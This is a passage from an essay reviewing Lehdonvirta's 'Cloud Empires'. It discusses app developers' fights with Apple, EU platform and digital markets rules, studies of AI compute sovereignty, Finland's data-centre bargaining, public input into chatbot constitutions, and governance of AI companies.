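The Coalition then backed state bills that would have let developers avoid Apple's payment system. North Dakota's senate voted one down in February 2021. A similar bill in Arizona failed the following month after Apple and Google lobbied against it, according to MacRumors' *Arizona Bill That Would Let Developers Avoid Apple's In-App Purchase Rules Scrapped* (2021). These bills came too late to have caused the fee cut. Their defeat shows the limits of a strategy based on money and connections, since Apple has more of both than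 the Coalition.

The large developers did better in court. In Epic's lawsuit, the court ordered Apple to let developers direct customers to purchases outside their apps. Apple complied but charged a 27 per cent fee on those purchases, and in 2025 the court ordered it to stop charging the fee, as Frankfurt Kurnit's *Apple Violated U.S. Court Order* explains. Apple appealed. The developers' campaign for legislation has moved to Congress. In July 2026 a group of smaller firms joined the Coalition in urging a House committee to advance the App Store Freedom Act, which would require Apple and Google to allow rival stores, according to the Coalition for App Fairness' *Coalition signs open letter to House Energy & Commerce Committee Leadership* (2026).

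### Medieval towns and the workers who came later

Lehdonvirta compares these developers to the townspeople of medieval Europe. Peasants were too poor to resist their feudal lords, but merchants and artisans prospered in the markets of the High Middle Ages and began to demand a say in how the lords governed the towns where they lived and traded. Many towns eventually won self-government, though at first only property-owning men took part. In the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries the working-class movement extended political rights to poorer men, and later to women. Lehdonvirta places today's platforms early in this history, before the first self-governing towns.

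The 2026 blog post *Book review* points out that the townspeople won with the help of powerful allies in the Church and often in the monarchy, which had its own quarrels with the lords. App developers have likewise relied on a congressman and on the courts. This is a little awkward for Lehdonvirta, who turned to users because he doubted that territorial governments could represent them. His programme may need the support of those governments even if he does not want them to rule.

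Muldoon's more serious objection is that the medieval middle classes, once they had won some power, used it mainly to defend their own economic interests. Propertied liberals were always hesitant about democracy and opposed it whenever it threatened to extend to the economy. The most important reforms came in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, and workers were their most resolute defenders. This history casts doubt on whether prosperous developers and merchants would fight for people who label data for a penny a task.

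Lehdonvirta accepts much of this history. In his account, too, the burghers win self-government for themselves, and workers then have to "come and expand those rights to everyone". He and Muldoon disagree about whether the burghers' self-government helps workers do this. People excluded from a town council can demand seats on it, whereas under a lord they had no such body to join. But those already included can use the council to keep others out. Established sellers who controlled a marketplace could vote for rules that disadvantage new ones, much as Gorog welcomed a rule against his cheaper competitors.

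Martín Harracá, a critic in the symposium that Ergen opened, asks which pitfalls of modern political institutions platforms should avoid. An obvious one would be a vote restricted to the prosperous. Lehdonvirta says little about how to prevent it. The second stage took centuries in Europe, but he expects it to go faster online because institutions there have changed so quickly. However, they changed quickly because owners can rewrite them at will, and owners have less reason to hurry when a change would reduce their power.

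Lehdonvirta's best evidence that better-off users will help others is the Upwork protest, in which some freelancers objected to a fee increase that did not affect them. They shared a platform with the people the increase hurt and could see them struggling. But those freelancers lost, and the developers who won were defending their own businesses. Lehdonvirta does not yet have an example of a group of platform users with both solidarity and power.

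Even generous burghers can only help other users on platforms that have burghers, and Turkopticon's organisers had to look for allies outside their platform. Rintamäki wishes the book had considered democracy for users other than the burghers, and thinks conventional regulation could support it.

### The Platform-to-Business Regulation

Rintamäki connects Lehdonvirta's proposal with the European Union's Platform-to-Business Regulation. The EU adopted it in 2019 to protect businesses that sell through online marketplaces, app stores and similar services, and it has applied since July 2020.

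A platform must normally give business users at least 15 days' notice before changing its terms, and they may end their contracts before the new terms apply. It must give reasons if it restricts or suspends a seller, and must normally give 30 days' warning before closing an account. It must also disclose the main factors that determine search rankings. All but small platforms must run a free system for handling complaints. Associations that represent businesses can take a platform to court for breaking these rules.

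Had the regulation been in force in 2017 and covered Gazdecki's business, Apple could have complied with it fully and still used clause 4.2.6 to put him out of business. Apple published the clause in June and planned to enforce it fully from January, which is far more than the required 15 days' notice. It stated the rule plainly, and a rejected developer could have learned the reason from the guidelines. Gazdecki would have had the right to end his contract, but that would not have helped him because he had nowhere else to sell.

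The regulation therefore offers fair procedure, which has some value to Lehdonvirta's programme because a platform that must explain each suspension will find it harder to punish organisers quietly. An association's right to sue is more useful. A single seller may be too poor or too frightened to bring a case that would benefit thousands of others, and an association can spread the cost and keep individual members out of it. But it can sue only to enforce the regulation, so it cannot challenge a high commission or a bad rule that the platform announced properly. The regulation comes closest to giving business users a say by encouraging platforms to draw up codes of conduct with them, but platforms are free to ignore this.

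The European Commission's first review, in 2023, found that many businesses did not know their rights and that platforms often complied only in part. On 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed repealing the regulation as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify EU digital law, according to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*. The Commission argues that newer laws cover much of the same ground. One of them, the Digital Services Act, requires many platforms to give reasons for suspensions. But sellers would lose the right to end a contract because of new terms, as well as the notice period that gives them time to object.

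The Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on the largest platforms, also complicates a repeal because it takes some of its definitions, including that of a search engine, from the older P2B Regulation. Göhsl (2026), in *The EU May Repeal P2B Regulation as Part of Its Digital Omnibus*, argues that legislators would have to amend the Digital Markets Act before repealing the regulation.

The proposal is not yet law. MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026) reports that two committees of the European Parliament produced a joint draft report in June 2026. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the Council, which represents the member states, agreed its position on 21 October. Parliament and the Council must agree on a common text before any repeal can take effect.

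### The Digital Markets Act

The Digital Markets Act applies to a handful of companies that the Commission has designated as gatekeepers, including Apple and Amazon. Most of its rules for app stores and marketplaces make it easier for developers and merchants to leave, or at least to do some business elsewhere. Apple must allow rival app stores on the iPhone and let developers tell customers about cheaper offers outside their apps. Amazon may not stop merchants from charging less on other sites. Other rules concern fairness rather than exit. Amazon may not use merchants' private sales data to compete with them, and Apple must give developers access to the App Store on reasonable terms.

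This approach avoids some of the drawbacks that Lehdonvirta sees in breaking up a platform. An iPhone owner can install a second store and keep the first, so developers do not have to persuade everyone to move at once. The approach would have especially suited Gazdecki's clients. Their customers rarely found the apps by browsing, and a diner who scans a code on a restaurant table could in principle get the app from anywhere. The move would be much harder for a game that depends on strangers discovering it in the App Store's charts.

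The value of the right depends on the terms Apple attaches to it. In April 2025 the Commission fined Apple €500 million for preventing developers from steering customers to offers outside the App Store. Apple appealed and rewrote its terms. That October the free-expression organisation ARTICLE 19 complained to the Commission that Apple's conditions still restricted other app stores and the installation of outside software (*Complaint against Apple Digital Markets Act*, 2025).

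Developers can complain in the same way, which gives them some influence over the regulator. The act does not require Apple to consult them before changing a rule, and it gives them no vote on the change. It also applies only in the EU, so an American company making apps for American pizzerias would still have to persuade Apple, Congress or a judge.

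## AI companies: control of computing power and models

Six months after *Cloud Empires* came out, Lehdonvirta (2023) wrote about a different source of company power, the chips and data centres that the AI industry calls compute. In *Behind AI, a massive infrastructure is changing geopolitics*, he pointed out that a single graphics processor from a high-end home computer would take about 288 years to train ChatGPT. AI companies instead run thousands of chips at once in large data centres, which even a medium-sized state may be unable to afford.

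Computing power has since become Lehdonvirta's main subject. In Aalto University's *The digital world isn’t a separate dimension in some virtual cloud*, he describes having long studied how technology giants came to dominate digital markets and how this affected smaller companies. He now studies how politics and business shape the geography of computing. The European Research Council has given him €2.5 million to map "global cloud empires" over five years, according to Aalto's news article *Cloud empires*.

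In *Cloud Empires*, a platform's users try to win some control over the company. Lehdonvirta's later work keeps the book's metaphor, but in it governments seek that control. He connects the two works only loosely. In a 2025 article on Finland, he cites the book for the point that technology companies have their own interests, which may differ from their home government's. He does not suggest that the companies' customers should organise.

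A government can take control of a data centre without giving the centre's users or workers a vote. Citizens of a democracy would gain some indirect influence, but the book's objection to territorial governments would still apply to customers abroad.

### Three levels of compute sovereignty

Governments worried about relying on foreign technology often say they want compute sovereignty. Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu (2025), in *AI Compute Sovereignty*, break this into three questions: how much AI compute is located in a country, which countries' companies own the data centres, and which countries' companies supply the chips.

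To answer them, the researchers checked the customer websites of nine cloud companies, which rent out computing power and together hold about 70 per cent of the world market. Three are American (Amazon, Google and Microsoft), three Chinese (Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent) and three European (Exoscale, Hetzner and OVHcloud). The websites show which chips a customer can rent in each place.

At the end of 2024 the nine companies had 225 cloud regions, or clusters of large, linked data centres, and 132 of these had AI chips. According to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, those 132 were spread over 33 countries, nine of which had only chips suited to running existing models, not to training new ones. The United States had 26, China 22 and the European Union 27. Brazil was the only South American country with any, and South Africa the only African one.

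The EU looks as strong as the United States in the number of regions on its territory, but European companies operated only six of the 132 regions. American companies operated 87 and Chinese companies 39, according to a New York Times report republished by the NZ Herald. Even if all six European-run regions were in the EU, foreign companies would have operated at least 21 of the EU's 27 regions.

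Only the United States and China had domestic chip suppliers, according to Voronoi's *The World's AI Compute Hubs*, a graphic based on the study. China still depended partly on American suppliers, because its companies used chips from the American firm Nvidia in 16 of their 19 regions abroad. The United States, in turn, depends on Taiwan, where factories produce most of Nvidia's chips. The study counts these chips as American because it classes a chip by the nationality of the company that sells it.

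Which level matters most depends on what a government fears. A government worried about damage to undersea cables will want data centres at home, while one worried about foreign court orders will care more about who owns them. If the concern is export controls, the government has to consider its access to chips. Kenya's president attended a state dinner in Washington in 2024, but a few months later the United States left Kenya off its list of countries with open access to advanced chips.

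Domestic compute is not always safer, either. Two days after Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, Ukraine began moving government records to foreign data centres, and it eventually put more than 10 petabytes from 27 ministries into Amazon's cloud. Ukraine gave up control at the first level to protect the state. Hawkins and her co-authors also point out that attracting data centres means using more energy, water and land.

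The count records which types of chip are available in each place but not how many, a serious limitation that OECD's *The geography of AI compute* acknowledges. A region with a few hundred chips therefore counts the same as one with a hundred thousand. The method also leaves out government supercomputers and private clusters, so an AI company could build the world's largest data centre for its own models without adding to its country's total. The study is therefore a better guide to who can rent compute than to who can train the most powerful models.

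Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, account for size by weighting data centres by the money invested in them. They collected data on 775 existing and planned projects outside the United States. American companies operated 18 per cent of the projects, but these accounted for 48 per cent of the investment. Among projects reportedly for AI, the share of investment was 56 per cent. The true American share may well be higher, because the researchers could not identify an operator for 36 per cent of the total investment. American companies accounted for three-quarters of the investment that had an identified operator.

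Those companies are subject to American law wherever their servers are. Both the United States and China have passed laws requiring their companies to hand over data on request, even if they store it abroad. Richardson and colleagues conclude that a country can build data centres in the name of sovereignty and still leave a foreign government with legal power over them.

### Finland's bargain with Google and Microsoft

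Microsoft is investing €3 billion in data centres near Helsinki. Since 2011, Google has run one in a former paper mill at Hamina, about 40 kilometres from the Russian border, and it has bought 1,400 hectares further north. In *Datakeskusinvestoinnit Suomeen*, Lehdonvirta (2025) asks whether Finland is getting a good deal.

Construction brings in money, but a finished data centre employs only a few dozen to a few hundred people. Most of the profit comes from turning raw computing into services such as games, banking systems and AI products. If foreign companies do all of that work abroad, he argues, Finland is in effect exporting electricity.

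Foreign ownership also carries political risks. The CLOUD Act, a 2018 American law, lets federal investigators seek data from an American company wherever the data is stored. The US government could in principle go further and order a company to cut off a country. Norway experienced some of the effects on 20 May 2025, when a fault in Microsoft's cloud stopped companies and state services from working for several hours. Lehdonvirta thinks a deliberate and complete cut-off is unlikely because the US could use it only once. The victim would then have to find another supplier, so a threat or a partial cut-off would be more useful.

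But Lehdonvirta also sees an advantage for the host country. Before a company builds a data centre, several countries compete for its investment, and it can more or less dictate terms. Afterwards it owns a very expensive building that it cannot move. The economist Raymond Vernon described this shift in bargaining power in 1971, and Lehdonvirta calls the finished data centre a hostage. This reverses the book's argument about exit, since in Finland it is Google that would find it hard to leave.

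Lehdonvirta cautions that a government that wants more investment will hesitate to make demands on the companies already there. Oil companies in Africa and Latin America kept the stronger bargaining position through informal deals with political elites. He thinks Finland's economy is too varied for that, and that the greater danger is that its authorities will not know how to use their new bargaining power. He suggests a national data centre strategy and mentions France, where American cloud companies in practice have to form joint ventures with local firms.

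The data centre may also give Finland less leverage than it seems to. Much of the money in such a project goes on imported equipment, and AI chips go out of date quickly. A company that fell out with Finland could install its next generation of chips in another country and let the old site run down. It would lose the building and the power lines, which are worth less than the chips.

If Finland does gain influence, legislators, municipalities and electricity network companies will exercise it. Finnish voters can hold at least the legislators and municipalities to account, but a German company that stores its data in Hamina cannot. There would be many such customers if the Nordic countries became Europe's "server room", as Lehdonvirta imagines.

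### A small firm that rents its model

Small companies that rent an AI model and build a product on it may be the closest equivalent to the book's app developers. Lehdonvirta developed his argument about exit with marketplaces in mind, so applying it to these companies is an inference rather than his own claim.

A five-person firm whose software summarises contracts for solicitors might pay an AI company a small fee each time the software sends a document to the company's model. If the AI company doubled its prices or banned legal work, the firm could switch to a rival's model. It would have to rewrite its instructions to the model and check that the summaries were still accurate, but the solicitors might not notice the change. Gazdecki could not switch away from Apple when it banned his template apps, because his clients' customers had iPhones.

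Network effects are much weaker for AI models than for marketplaces. A seller joins a marketplace because the buyers are there, but a firm that rents an AI model gains little from other firms renting the same one. It can leave without persuading anyone else to move, so the collective action problem at the centre of the book largely disappears. Lehdonvirta's objection to splitting up platforms, that users would lose the people they came to reach, is also weak here. Ordinary competition may therefore restrain the suppliers of AI models better than it restrains Apple.

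Switching suppliers helps a firm only if there are enough suppliers with different policies. If the few companies with the best models all banned legal work, switching between them would achieve nothing. A firm that has trained a model further for its own needs might also have to repeat that work with a new supplier.

Firms may also become dependent on a cloud provider. Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out other developers' models as well as computing power, so a firm can change its model and still rely on the same provider. *Digital Sovereignty as a Quality Attribute for Software Architectures* (2026) quotes observers who believe that European governments and companies "rarely even manage to switch a service from one US supplier to another". A firm of five has less to move than a ministry, but also fewer staff to do the work.

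A firm can avoid depending on a model's developer by using an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. But it would still need chips, and it would probably rent them from a cloud company. Connections to distant data centres can also be slow. Qhala, a Kenyan start-up building a model for African languages, uses data centres outside Africa, and its staff cram their work into the morning because connections are faster while American programmers are asleep.

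The book's argument would apply again if solicitors began looking for such tools in a store inside a popular chatbot. The contract firm would then have to list its tool there and accept the store owner's terms.

### Workers inside and outside the laboratories

By Lehdonvirta's reasoning about resources, safety researchers at a leading AI company should be among the workers best able to speak up, because they have scarce skills and good prospects elsewhere. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three such researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information.

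The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety, as the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way of communicating with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, but said that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the researchers said they feared that what the company had said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

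It is unclear from these accounts who is right, but OpenAI was a party to the dispute and could end it by dismissing the other side, much as a platform can expel a user who complains. The researchers can at least look for work at another laboratory, which is why Lehdonvirta thinks employees are less trapped than app developers. But their departure does not help the colleagues who stay, or members of the public who want to know what the researchers told METR.

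People who label data for AI companies have much less to fall back on. In Kenya, some of them have formed the Data Labelers Association, and Turkopticon now organises data workers well beyond Mechanical Turk. Both face a difficulty that Mechanical Turk workers did not have with Amazon. Labellers often work for a contractor, so the AI company that ultimately pays for the work can say it does not employ them and switch to another contractor. If the workers reached an agreement with the contractor alone, they might lose their jobs, so they would need the AI company to sign as well.

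### Asking the public how a model should behave

Users of a chatbot might want a say in how it answers questions about religion, for example, or when it refuses a request. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, had about 1,000 Americans propose rules for a chatbot and vote on each other's proposals. They used Polis, an online tool designed to find statements that different groups agree on. The researchers turned the most widely supported proposals into a "constitution", a list of principles that Anthropic uses to train its models.

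They then trained one model on the public's list of principles and another on Anthropic's own, as Huang, Siddarth, Lovitt and colleagues describe in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024). The two lists overlapped by about half. The models did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, so the experiment gave no sign that public input makes a model less capable. The model trained on the public's principles also showed less social bias.

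The result did not bind Anthropic, so the exercise was not a political institution by Lehdonvirta's definition. The company decided what to ask, whom to ask and what to do with the answers, and it kept its own constitution for the models it sold. It later used one principle from the exercise, on respect for disabled people, in Claude 3. Anthropic also chose participants from a narrower group than Lehdonvirta would want, since a chatbot's users live all over the world.

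Turning such an exercise into a vote would be difficult but possible. A company could promise to adopt any principle that passed with a large enough majority, unless an independent panel found it dangerous. The company would have to accept that users might choose rules that made the product less profitable.

### Audits and sovereignty rules

Unlike users and workers, governments can compel AI companies to act, but the American government has so far preferred to reach an agreement with them. On 29 September 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December.

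Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring the auditors. An auditor could still be useful, particularly if employees could take their concerns to it without risking their jobs. But the companies choose the auditors, and voluntary commitments are easier to abandon than laws.

Current European proposals concern who supplies the technology. The EU's planned Cloud and AI Development Act has four tiers of sovereignty, with stricter requirements for European ownership and local operation as the infrastructure becomes more sensitive. Tech Policy Press' *Which AI Sovereignty Are You Buying* explains that the Act aims to keep non-EU providers from running the cloud infrastructure for sensitive work. A Finnish ministry might then have a supplier that no American court can give orders to, but the ministry's staff and the citizens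 whose records it holds would have no more say over the supplier's rules than before, except through the ministry. The Digital Markets Act does at least give business users some rights of their own against the largest platforms.

American cloud companies have responded by selling sovereignty themselves. Amazon has been setting up a European cloud in Germany whose management and technology are separate from those of its American operations. Lehdonvirta is sceptical and asks, "If sovereignty has to be bought as a service, is it really sovereignty?" He also wonders what would happen to the data if the company stopped providing the service.

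Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*, a survey of products from five American companies, gives his doubts some support. The products increase domestic control over data and infrastructure. But they also deepen customers' reliance on the companies that sell them, as CIO Dive reported. A country that builds its AI systems around Nvidia's products would find it expensive to switch to Intel or AMD. OpenAI's offering may improve local access to its best models without giving the customer more control over the underlying systems.

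Public money could make this dependence worse. In February 2025 the EU outlined plans to invest €200 billion in AI projects, including data centres. Unless Europe develops its own chips, much of the spending on equipment will presumably go to Nvidia. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* argues that countries which build national data centres to escape American clouds only move their dependence to another layer of American technology. This is true of chips, but relying on American chips is less dangerous than relying on American clouds. If an American supplier stops selling chips, a country can keep using the ones it has, at least until they wear out, whereas an American cloud company could stop a hospital's systems within minutes.

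Bill Whyman (2025) argues in *Sovereign Cloud–AI Conundrum* that sovereign controls on cloud computing raise prices, slow growth and reduce innovation. He accepts that governments have legitimate interests to protect, but thinks many now demand far more than security requires, including majority local ownership. He also says that a country can have sovereign AI without a sovereign cloud. His argument is strongest for ordinary workloads, where a business would pay more every year for protection it may never need, and weaker for a tax office or a hospital, where a few days without service could do more harm than years of higher bills. If the EU's tiers work as intended, they will confine the strictest rules to cases like these last two.

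Even if the cost were acceptable, almost no country could become completely independent, because AI depends on minerals, energy, chips, networks and skilled people as well as data centres. Brookings (2026) recommends "managed interdependence" instead. Governments would identify where they depend on others, spread their purchases among several suppliers and partners, and require technical standards that make it easier to switch between them. Lehdonvirta's hope that Google will come to depend a little more on Finland fits this approach.

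Such standards would help both the small contract firm and the ministry, because either could leave a supplier whose terms it disliked. A European ownership rule would help the firm much less, because a European supplier could also raise its prices.
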